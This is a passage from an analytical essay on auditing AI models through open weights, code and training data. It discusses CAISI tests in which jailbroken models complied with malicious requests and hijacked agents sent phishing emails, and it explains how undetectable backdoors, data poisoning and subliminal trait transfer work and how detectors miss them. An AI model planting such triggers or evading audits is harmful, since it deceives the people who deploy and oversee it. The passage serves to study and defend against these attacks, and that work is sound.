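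Liu and Yang conclude that a hospital could have such a model audited without making the vendor disclose its weights. This is convincing for networks like theirs, which have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly to them, so an auditor can map their behavior quite thoroughly by trying different values. But a language model with a three-token trigger has a vast number of possible inputs, and the ones next to the trigger may give no sign of it.

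### Faults in released models

The best-known outside evaluation of open models is probably CAISI's September 2025 report on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

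CAISI was not neutral. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Public weights help here, because a sceptic can run similar tests on the same models without permission from DeepSeek or CAISI. But CAISI did not need the weights to find these faults. It also ran the comparison on closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and anyone with ordinary access to DeepSeek's service could have asked the same questions.

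In a later evaluation, CAISI (2026) used the weights to run DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own machines, which kept its private test questions off DeepSeek's servers. A developer cannot prepare a model for questions it has never seen. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

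CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten practical tasks in building attacks on software. CAISI again downloaded the weights, so filters on the developer's service could not have affected the results, and it notes that the same tests on that service might come out differently. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, CAISI used versions with some of their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Outsiders don't need to ask the developer for this kind of special access when a model's weights are open.

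The assessment also warns that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals altogether. CAISI did not test altered versions, so it left out the one safeguard test that required modifying the model.

In an audit of models for running power grids, access to source code mattered more than access to weights. Grid operators must calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply and safely, and some researchers train neural networks to approximate this calculation. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) devised 13 ways to rewrite the description of a grid without changing the grid itself, such as renumbering its connection points or listing one generator as two smaller ones. A consistent model should give the same answer each time.

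Of the 17 configurations tested, two were trained models that their developers had released and 15 had random weights. Each failed at least six of the 13 tests, and at least four when the tolerance was a thousand times looser. These failures are not necessarily dangerous, because two different answers may both be workable. But a model's measured accuracy may depend partly on the order in which someone happened to list the equipment. The tests only compare outputs, so queries would have been enough to find the problem.

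Peng and Nair read the source code of one released model, GridSFM-Open, to explain its failures, and replaced intermediate values one group at a time to see where the answers diverged. They traced the discrepancies to an indexing bug and three other unreliable steps, all in the code that prepares data for the neural network. The bug made the program count lists of power lines and transformers instead of the lines and transformers themselves. The weights apparently did not cause the failures, since versions of the two released models with random weights passed and failed the same tests overall as the trained versions. Peng and Nair have not yet tested a repaired model. They suggest that developers who keep their weights secret could publish signed records of such tests, which outsiders could check without seeing the model.

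## Can anyone tell what a model will do by reading its weights?

Peng and Nair could point to the lines that made a power-grid model inconsistent because the fault was in source code, but a fault in an AI model's weights has no such line. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this objection to open AI models in an interview for Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (July 2025). He said that people can see the source code of open-source software, but that with AI "we can't see inside the model", which is why people speak of open weights instead. He also thought that one benefit of open source, that many people can work on a shared program and add to each other's work, mostly doesn't carry over to AI.

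The interviewer had asked whether free models would take Anthropic's customers, and Amodei had a commercial reason to call open source a "red herring". Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look at every number in it, so his objection is wrong if taken literally. He presumably meant that looking at the numbers is not the same as understanding them, which is just as true of a company's own secret models. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes research, says of large language models in general that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The objection is therefore a reason not to treat published weights like published source code, but closed models are no easier to understand.

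### Why the numbers are hard to read

In the lender's three-weight network, a reader could see that the −3 belonged to the district. A large language model is harder to read because its neurons tend to respond to mixtures of things that don't match any idea a person would have. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features.

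Suppose the lender's network must remember three facts about an applicant but has only two neurons to store them in. It can give each fact its own pair of numbers:

| Fact about the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | 1 | 0 |
| Is a farmer | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Is a veteran | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a fact, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that fact's pair, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. For a farmer, the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87. The result for "farmer" is then 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, while the other two facts each give about −0.5, which becomes zero. The scheme works, but neuron 1 helps represent all three facts, so a weight attached to it means nothing by itself.

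The network also fails on rare applicants. It registers a farmer who is also a veteran as half of each. For a veteran farmer who lives in the district, both neurons are at zero, and the network gives the same output as if none of the three facts were true. Anyone with the table can predict these failures, but training produces no such table, and a large model may have millions of features.

The second difficulty is that behaviour depends on the input as well as the weights. A neuron of the lender's kind, max(0, …), is on for some inputs and off for others, so the network in effect performs a different calculation for each pattern of neurons that are on. A layer of 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, though some may never occur. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) point out in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*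 that formal methods can prove that a small network obeys a rule for every input, but the computation needed rises quickly with the size of the network. Somebody also has to write the rule down exactly, which is feasible for "never approve a loan above this amount" but which nobody has managed for "never give a harmful answer".

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

For some networks, it is provably difficult to tell what they will do by reading their weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether the program contains such a backdoor.

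The first theorem covers the case where the bank can only send queries. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can put a backdoor into any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) so that no efficient tester with access to both the original and the altered version can find an input on which they differ.

The second theorem shows that even if a bank has the architecture, the weights and the training data, an efficient inspector can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the program has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one using random Fourier features and the other a single hidden layer of max(0, …) neurons. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the final layer. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, one about lattices and one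 about finding hidden structure in random data. As is usual in cryptography, these assumptions are unproven, but nobody has found a fast solution to the problems. An inspector with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

The white-box result rules out a general method of inspection that works on every network, but it leaves open whether anybody can hide a backdoor this well in a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they conclude from it that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must accept the risk. The result is also a problem for advocates of full openness. Publishing code and data would not expose the dishonest company in the second theorem, because it uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could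 protect itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them.

A later paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), shows that defence against backdoors is impossible for any class of functions rich enough to disguise how a program works, even if the attacker has to use a randomly chosen trigger. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found ways to remove or weaken some backdoors without detecting them. Whether these methods work depends on the model's task. They only need to query the model, so access to its weights doesn't help here.

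The most common attack on language models may also be easier to undo than the 2022 theorems suggest. An attacker poisons the training data with examples that pair a trigger with the desired response, and the model learns this rule through ordinary training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) observed that a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, because the attacker could not have planted a rule that was too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found no exceptions. However, the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor and may not have any until after an attack. Kaneko also did not prove anything about detecting whether a backdoor exists.

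### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could identify what a small network was for when given its weights as plain text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes their results. Astra identified the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the shape that each of three image generators drew (circles, squares or triangles). Given the middle layers of three small text models, it identified the language each had learned. In four attempts, it could not identify from the weights which of two versions of a 270-million-weight language model flattered its users, but it succeeded when given the models' internal attention patterns as they processed text.

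Astra also repaired networks, including a larger language model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one internal direction and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days checking and extending these findings. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 again named the right game every time, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. The models were therefore reading the weights, though mostly those in the first layer. Each game uses a ten-by-ten grid, and each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known type of object. If no object ever occupied a square during training,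 the weights for that square keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a map of where objects appeared, and a few lines of ordinary code can turn it into a heat map that people can read as well.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own to test what else Astra could detect. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but called the game Frogger and failed to identify the ship as the source of the bullets. These errors concern what the actions do, which an auditor would want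 to know.

Some of what looks like reading weights is guessing from context. When Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three text models, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one of the models had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a simpler example. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, so its training data can be guessed without reading any weights.

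The Turing researchers then tried an audit. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one, and it had to identify the poisoned one without running any code. It was right in all 10 runs when the poison had been in the data throughout training. When the poison was added in a short extra round of training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

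Astra never found the keyword or the gibberish. In the ten successful runs, it noticed that the values of a few special tokens, which almost never occur in normal text, had changed in only one model, and it mistook those tokens for the trigger. These changes were probably left over from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the harder case, it mostly concluded, also wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early. This would still be useful as an alarm, but an organisation would learn nothing true from it about what its model might do.

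The setup also made the task easier, because Astra knew that one of the two models was bad. In an earlier pilot by the independent researcher Fatih Bulut, an AI reviewer picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it reviewed models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. People who download a model rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

Reading a model's weights is also a poor way to confirm that it has no flaws. Nusrat and Nusrat trained networks with as few as 433 weights to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should check, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the hospital's four rules. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but it found only one of three hidden triggers and recognized only two of five healthy networks as healthy. Running each network on a large set of requests and comparing its decisions with the rules revealed every flaw.

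How readable a network is depends a good deal on how it was made. When Astra writes a game-playing network itself, it works out a strategy and encodes it in a few large weights. Goworek and colleagues had two AI models each translate one such network into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Training rarely produces such orderly weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks and let it write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on networks trained on data, and in 228 the answer also depended on real data that Astra had not seen.

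In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on an assumption that it never properly checked. Newer models are overcoming these limits quickly. On 30 of the problems that Astra found hardest, Astra solved 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. Still, these are small networks, and reading a model's weights does not show what inputs it will receive.

### A one-page summary of a weight change

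*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is the most careful test so far of reading weights for backdoors, but it covers the easier problem of working out what an update changed. In its scenario, a company has a model it trusts and receives an updated version from a supplier, with a short brief explaining the update's purpose. The main backdoor affects programming help. If a prompt contains a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial", the code the model writes sends its web requests to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test.

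A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and summarizes the difference on a page with two tables of 40 rows. The first table covers every layer. For each matrix that writes to the model's running internal state, the script finds the main directions of the change and lists the tokens, from a vocabulary of 262,144, that align most closely with them.

The second table looks only at the last feed-forward block, a part of the network just before the output. Six example tasks with correct answers supply 115 tokens. The script turns each token into its vector e, puts it through the old and new versions of the block, g₀ and g₁, and scores the difference against the whole vocabulary:

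scores = E · (g₁(e) − g₀(e)),

where E holds one output vector for each token. (This leaves out some rescaling.) It then lists the five tokens whose scores rise most, and counts how many of 22 clean updates show the same rise. On the page of one backdoored update, a row shows that where the model is about to write "test", the update pushes up "invalid", as none of the 22 clean updates did. Most other rows are noise. The script never runs text through either model, and the page cannot show the trigger.

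Astra reads the page, the brief and the example tasks, then estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover. An estimate above 50 per cent counts as a flag. Bulut made 1,520 updates to Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google, and set the criteria for success before building the test set.

Astra flagged 40 of the 47 updates that had learned the main backdoor, and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. Its verdicts depended on the evidence, since it flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirection, and only one when the brief permitted the redirection.

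Most of this success, however, was due to the page rather than to Astra. A simple script that looks for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though with more false alarms (26 of 320), and the overall difference between it and Astra could have been due to chance. The page works best on the kind of backdoor it was built for. Astra flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to another new destination, but 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another AI model proposed two further harmful changes, and Astra caught 2 of the 16 updates containing them.

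Bulut compared the page with a test that takes only twelve runs of the models. The old and new versions each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, but without the trigger phrase. A script then lists the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely, and Astra reads that list instead of the page.

| Updates that Astra flagged | From the weight page | From the test that runs the models |
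|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers retrained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |

Adapters are small sets of weights added to a model to modify it with little compute. Those in the study changed only the attention layers, so the last feed-forward block stayed the same and the second table was empty. Running the models worked better because the update made "invalid" slightly more likely even without the secret phrase. An attacker who knew about either test might train away this effect or disguise the change in the weights. The study's biggest gap is that Bulut did not test such an attacker, since people who plant backdoors professionally would read it.

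The false alarms matter more than 7 in 320 might suggest, because most updates are presumably harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 updates contain this backdoor. The expected number of correct flags is 10 × 40/47, or about 9, and the expected number of false ones is 9,990 × 7/320, or about 218. The chance that a flagged update really has a backdoor is then

8.5 / (8.5 + 218.5) ≈ 0.04.

So about 9 of 227 flags would be correct, and one or two backdoors would be missed. If the true false alarm rate is 4.07 per cent, the top of the range consistent with the data, about 415 flags would include the same 9 correct ones. The test that runs the models would give about 72 flags, of which about 10 would be correct, but this estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single false alarm in 160.

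Narrowing 10,000 updates to 227, each with a specific claim to check, is worth doing. But one flag is not enough evidence to accuse a supplier, and an unflagged update may still contain a backdoor, since the calculation covers only one kind.

There is less evidence on larger models. The page worked on all nine backdoored updates of a model with a billion weights, with no false alarms among 27 clean ones. Bulut also cites work by Zeng and colleagues on models with 8 to 31 billion weights and backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73 per cent of the altered models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. Both raised few false alarms on 103 unaltered models, but Astra gave no verdict on 102 of those.

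### Training models to be readable

Amodei's objection applies to present models, and legibility can improve. One approach is to build better tools for reading existing models. Sparse autoencoders, which had mixed results in the auditing experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, find millions of features in a large model. Goworek and colleagues note that a newer tool from Anthropic produces more text about a model's workings than the model itself writes, which is too much for anyone to read. AI agents might be able to read it all, and they would need only patience, not more skill than a human expert. Some specialists have adopted more modest goals. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a research team that now judges its methods by whether they help with testable safety problems on today's models.

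The other approach is to train a model that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

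One of these circuits, which has nine connections, determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, a second records which mark opened it, and a later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and reading it did let people predict what the model would do. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it use too many. Both predictions were right for the complete model as well as the cut-down circuit. For the July 2026 letter's comparison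 with open-source software to hold, people would have to be able to do this on a large scale, reading a mechanism, finding the fault and working out which input will trigger it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Each circuit they explained by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. The harder circuits would have been difficult to trace without examples of the task.

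A tidy circuit may also mislead, because cutting away most of a network can leave a part that gets the right answers by a route the whole network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues checked that removing the circuit damages the model's performance, but accept that their method is not a perfect test. The question is still open. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the optimistic view, but cites a critique arguing that such circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful to the whole network.

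A developer who wanted to publish a readable model would therefore have to give up much of its ability, and customers have shown little sign of wanting that trade. The developer could instead keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one beside it, with translators between the two at every layer. Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer model. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text and translated the change back, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment worked less well. They suggest building such sparse models for narrow but important matters, such as deception. The training requires the ordinary model's internal values, so outsiders could attempt it on any open-weight model they can afford to run, but would need the developer's help with a closed one.

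## What does open training data reveal?

A model's weights are mostly unreadable, but its training data is text and images that people can examine. In the lender's case, the old loan records could show where the −3 came from. Advocates of openness still disagree about whether open-source AI must include its data. The strongest argument for including it comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset in which Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in December 2023.

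### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit organisation, built the LAION-5B dataset from a crawl of the web, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Each of the dataset's 5.8 billion entries gives an image's web address, its caption and a few computed values, such as the probability that the image is explicit, but not the image itself. Anyone training a model on the images has to download them from those addresses.

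*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used this information to search for abuse images without looking at them. According to Thiel's interview in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), the team first took the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches.

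The team then used numerical descriptions of the images to find the ones most similar to each confirmed match, which gave them hundreds of thousands more images to check with PhotoDNA. They also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that researchers found 3,226 suspected abuse images in the dataset, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. About 30 per cent of the image addresses the researchers checked no longer worked, so people who had downloaded the images earlier may have received more abuse images.

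LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. It then compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version on August 30, 2024 (LAION, 2024). LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of those links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for images the organisations already knew about. Thiel guessed that the true total might be two to five times what the team had found.

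If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images from its dataset, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of other entries, which hides the abuse links among them.

Outsiders could not have run this check on a closed dataset, because it requires the images, their addresses or their fingerprints. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. LAION suffered a scandal that companies with secret datasets avoided, which gives developers a bad incentive to keep their data secret. Thiel noted that some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training.

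Openness did not lead to a quick discovery, though. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew by 2021 that their datasets might contain such images. The Stanford team started only after someone who had failed to get action elsewhere approached them. Few other people could have checked, because searching for abuse images is generally illegal.

Disclosure to LAION, the dataset's maker, also went badly. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, whereas the people who found the PHP flaw warned those who could fix it before publicizing it.

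Cleaning the data also did not fix the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an old version of Stable Diffusion stayed easily accessible until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. Stanford had called this version the most popular model for generating explicit images, and Thiel had estimated in 2023 that probably thousands of models were based on it.

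### Tracing what a model writes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, develops the Olmo language models and has released their training data. It has also released training logs and thousands of intermediate versions of the models, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

When training data is public, users can look for the source of a model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an Olmo answer with all of the model's training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool has an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search. About 42 halvings are enough, and a typical answer takes 4.5 seconds. When Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found web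 pages with the same words, so a user could judge whether to trust them.

The tool finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

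### Test answers in the training data

Developers and regulators judge models largely by their scores on standard tests. If the training data included the answers, the scores may be too high, and the same could happen with safety tests.

Ai2 tried to prevent this. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its team built a tool to remove test questions and concentrated on the middle stage of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training on general text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) then found at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in data from a later stage. Ai2 has since fixed the error, which outsiders found after the developer had missed it, as advocates of openness hope will happen.

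Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for reworded questions. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1 per cent of the earlier data for passages close in meaning to each test question. An AI model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in the passage would be enough to solve the test question. By this measure, they found duplicates for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming tests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

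The 100 per cent figure should be read with some caution. In a manual check, the AI judge accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate passages as duplicates. At that rate, it would almost certainly accept at least one of 100 unrelated passages. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors.

Their training experiments are better evidence that rewording matters. The researchers trained models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR questions that they had held back from training. Outsiders cannot search a closed developer's data to see how much of a score comes from training on reworded test questions.

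### Retraining with one thing changed

Finding a text in the training data does not prove that it affected the model. To test that, researchers have to change the data and train again. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Olmo 3 model solved far more mathematics problems when made to begin its answer with "Okay". In one stage of its training data, 83 per cent of the artificial examples of reasoning began with that word. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage and retrained the model. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the model trained on the original data.

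However, "Okay" still worked about as well as "Chicken", probably because the model had learned that association earlier. So an auditor who deletes a suspicious text from one part of the data may not remove its effect.

Such comparisons take less compute when a developer has published a complete training run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes repeating one stage of OLMo 2's training with extra documents inserted and comparing the result with Ai2's original run.

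In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, whose training data differed only in what it contained about AI. Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

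| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios matched to the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the data. The benefit of the good examples lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed in the system prompt to behave well, the model trained on the good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time on the matched scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The bad examples had a less consistent effect. After the same later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

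These are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, and the reported error margins cover variation in how the questions were worded, not variation between repeated training runs. But the difference between 45 and 9 per cent is large, and people could not have traced it to the data by studying one finished model. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 an hour that would be $40,000, which many universities could afford, but retraining a leading model would cost far more.

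### What people miss in the data

Nobody can read a whole training dataset. OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens are roughly 3.5 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year about 115,000 years. Auditors therefore search by computer, and must know what to search for. Thiel searched with fingerprints of known images, and Spiesberger and colleagues with the test questions.

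An attacker can put a few harmful documents on the web for developers to collect as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the data, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

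The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If documents average 1,500 tokens, the dataset had about 173 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would then have a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. A program could easily flag gibberish but might miss a poisoned document written in normal prose.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some reason to think such effects weaken. Training on poisoned public discussions made models favour one name over another, but the larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15 per cent of that shift after assistant training.

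Open training data is much more useful for investigating a backdoor once somebody knows its trigger. With an index like the one behind OLMoTrace, it takes seconds to find the documents that contain the trigger, whereas finding a backdoor from the weights is hard even for the best AI models.

Some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would find suspicious. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through text unrelated to that trait. For example, when a teacher that has a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

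In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a backdoor from a teacher model to a student model. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student was trained on the teacher's number sequences and on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone. It then answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names.

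Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights rather than just a small adapter, and that changing the system prompt usually weakened or removed it. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it when training all the weights of a small model.

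The effect also appeared between models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, but it was usually slight. Among the students that clearly picked up the preference, the typical rise was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35 when teacher and student were the same model. In one version of the experiment, random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. No single document would look odd in that case, because the signal is in the frequencies across the whole dataset.

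In October 2026, Anthropic reported that data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An auditor would therefore want to know what any synthetic training data contains, which model generated it, and how the developer trained that model.

### What developers disclose, and why they withhold the rest

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the kinds of data, the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. California's AB 2013 requires a high-level description of the training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer used synthetic data.

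A publisher can learn from a summary that a developer probably used its website, and a regulator can learn that a model was trained on a dataset with known problems. But a summary would not have been enough for the checks described above, because Thiel needed the address of each image, Spiesberger and colleagues needed the text of the documents, and Tice and colleagues needed data they could train on again.

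Developers have reasons to publish no more than this. Copyright law limits what they can share, which is partly why LAION distributed links instead of images, and a company that released its full dataset would give copyright owners evidence to use against it in court. Privacy is another reason. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and Liu and colleagues accept that their tracing tool makes personal information in the data easier to find. Companies also compete on how well they choose and clean their data, and publishing it would let rivals copy that work.

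These are stronger arguments against publishing the data than against letting outsiders check it. Thiel wanted closed datasets to be auditable too. LAION removed its 2,236 links by comparing fingerprints, without opening any images. A closed developer could let a child-protection organisation run the same comparison on its private data and publish the number of matches.

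## Is the published system the one that is running?

An outsider can learn about a system in use from published code, weights or data only if the operator runs what it published. The lender from the first section could publish the weights 1, 0 and 0.5, under which the district has no effect, but run 1, −3 and 0.5 on its own server, and nobody could tell from the published file.

A chatbot has more parts that can differ from the published version. Its answers depend on the weights, the system prompt, filters that screen questions and answers, tools such as web search, and settings such as how long the model reasons. The operator can change any of these within hours, and the user sees only the answer. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, states that the site's staff cannot verify whether a proprietary service's reply comes from the model alone.

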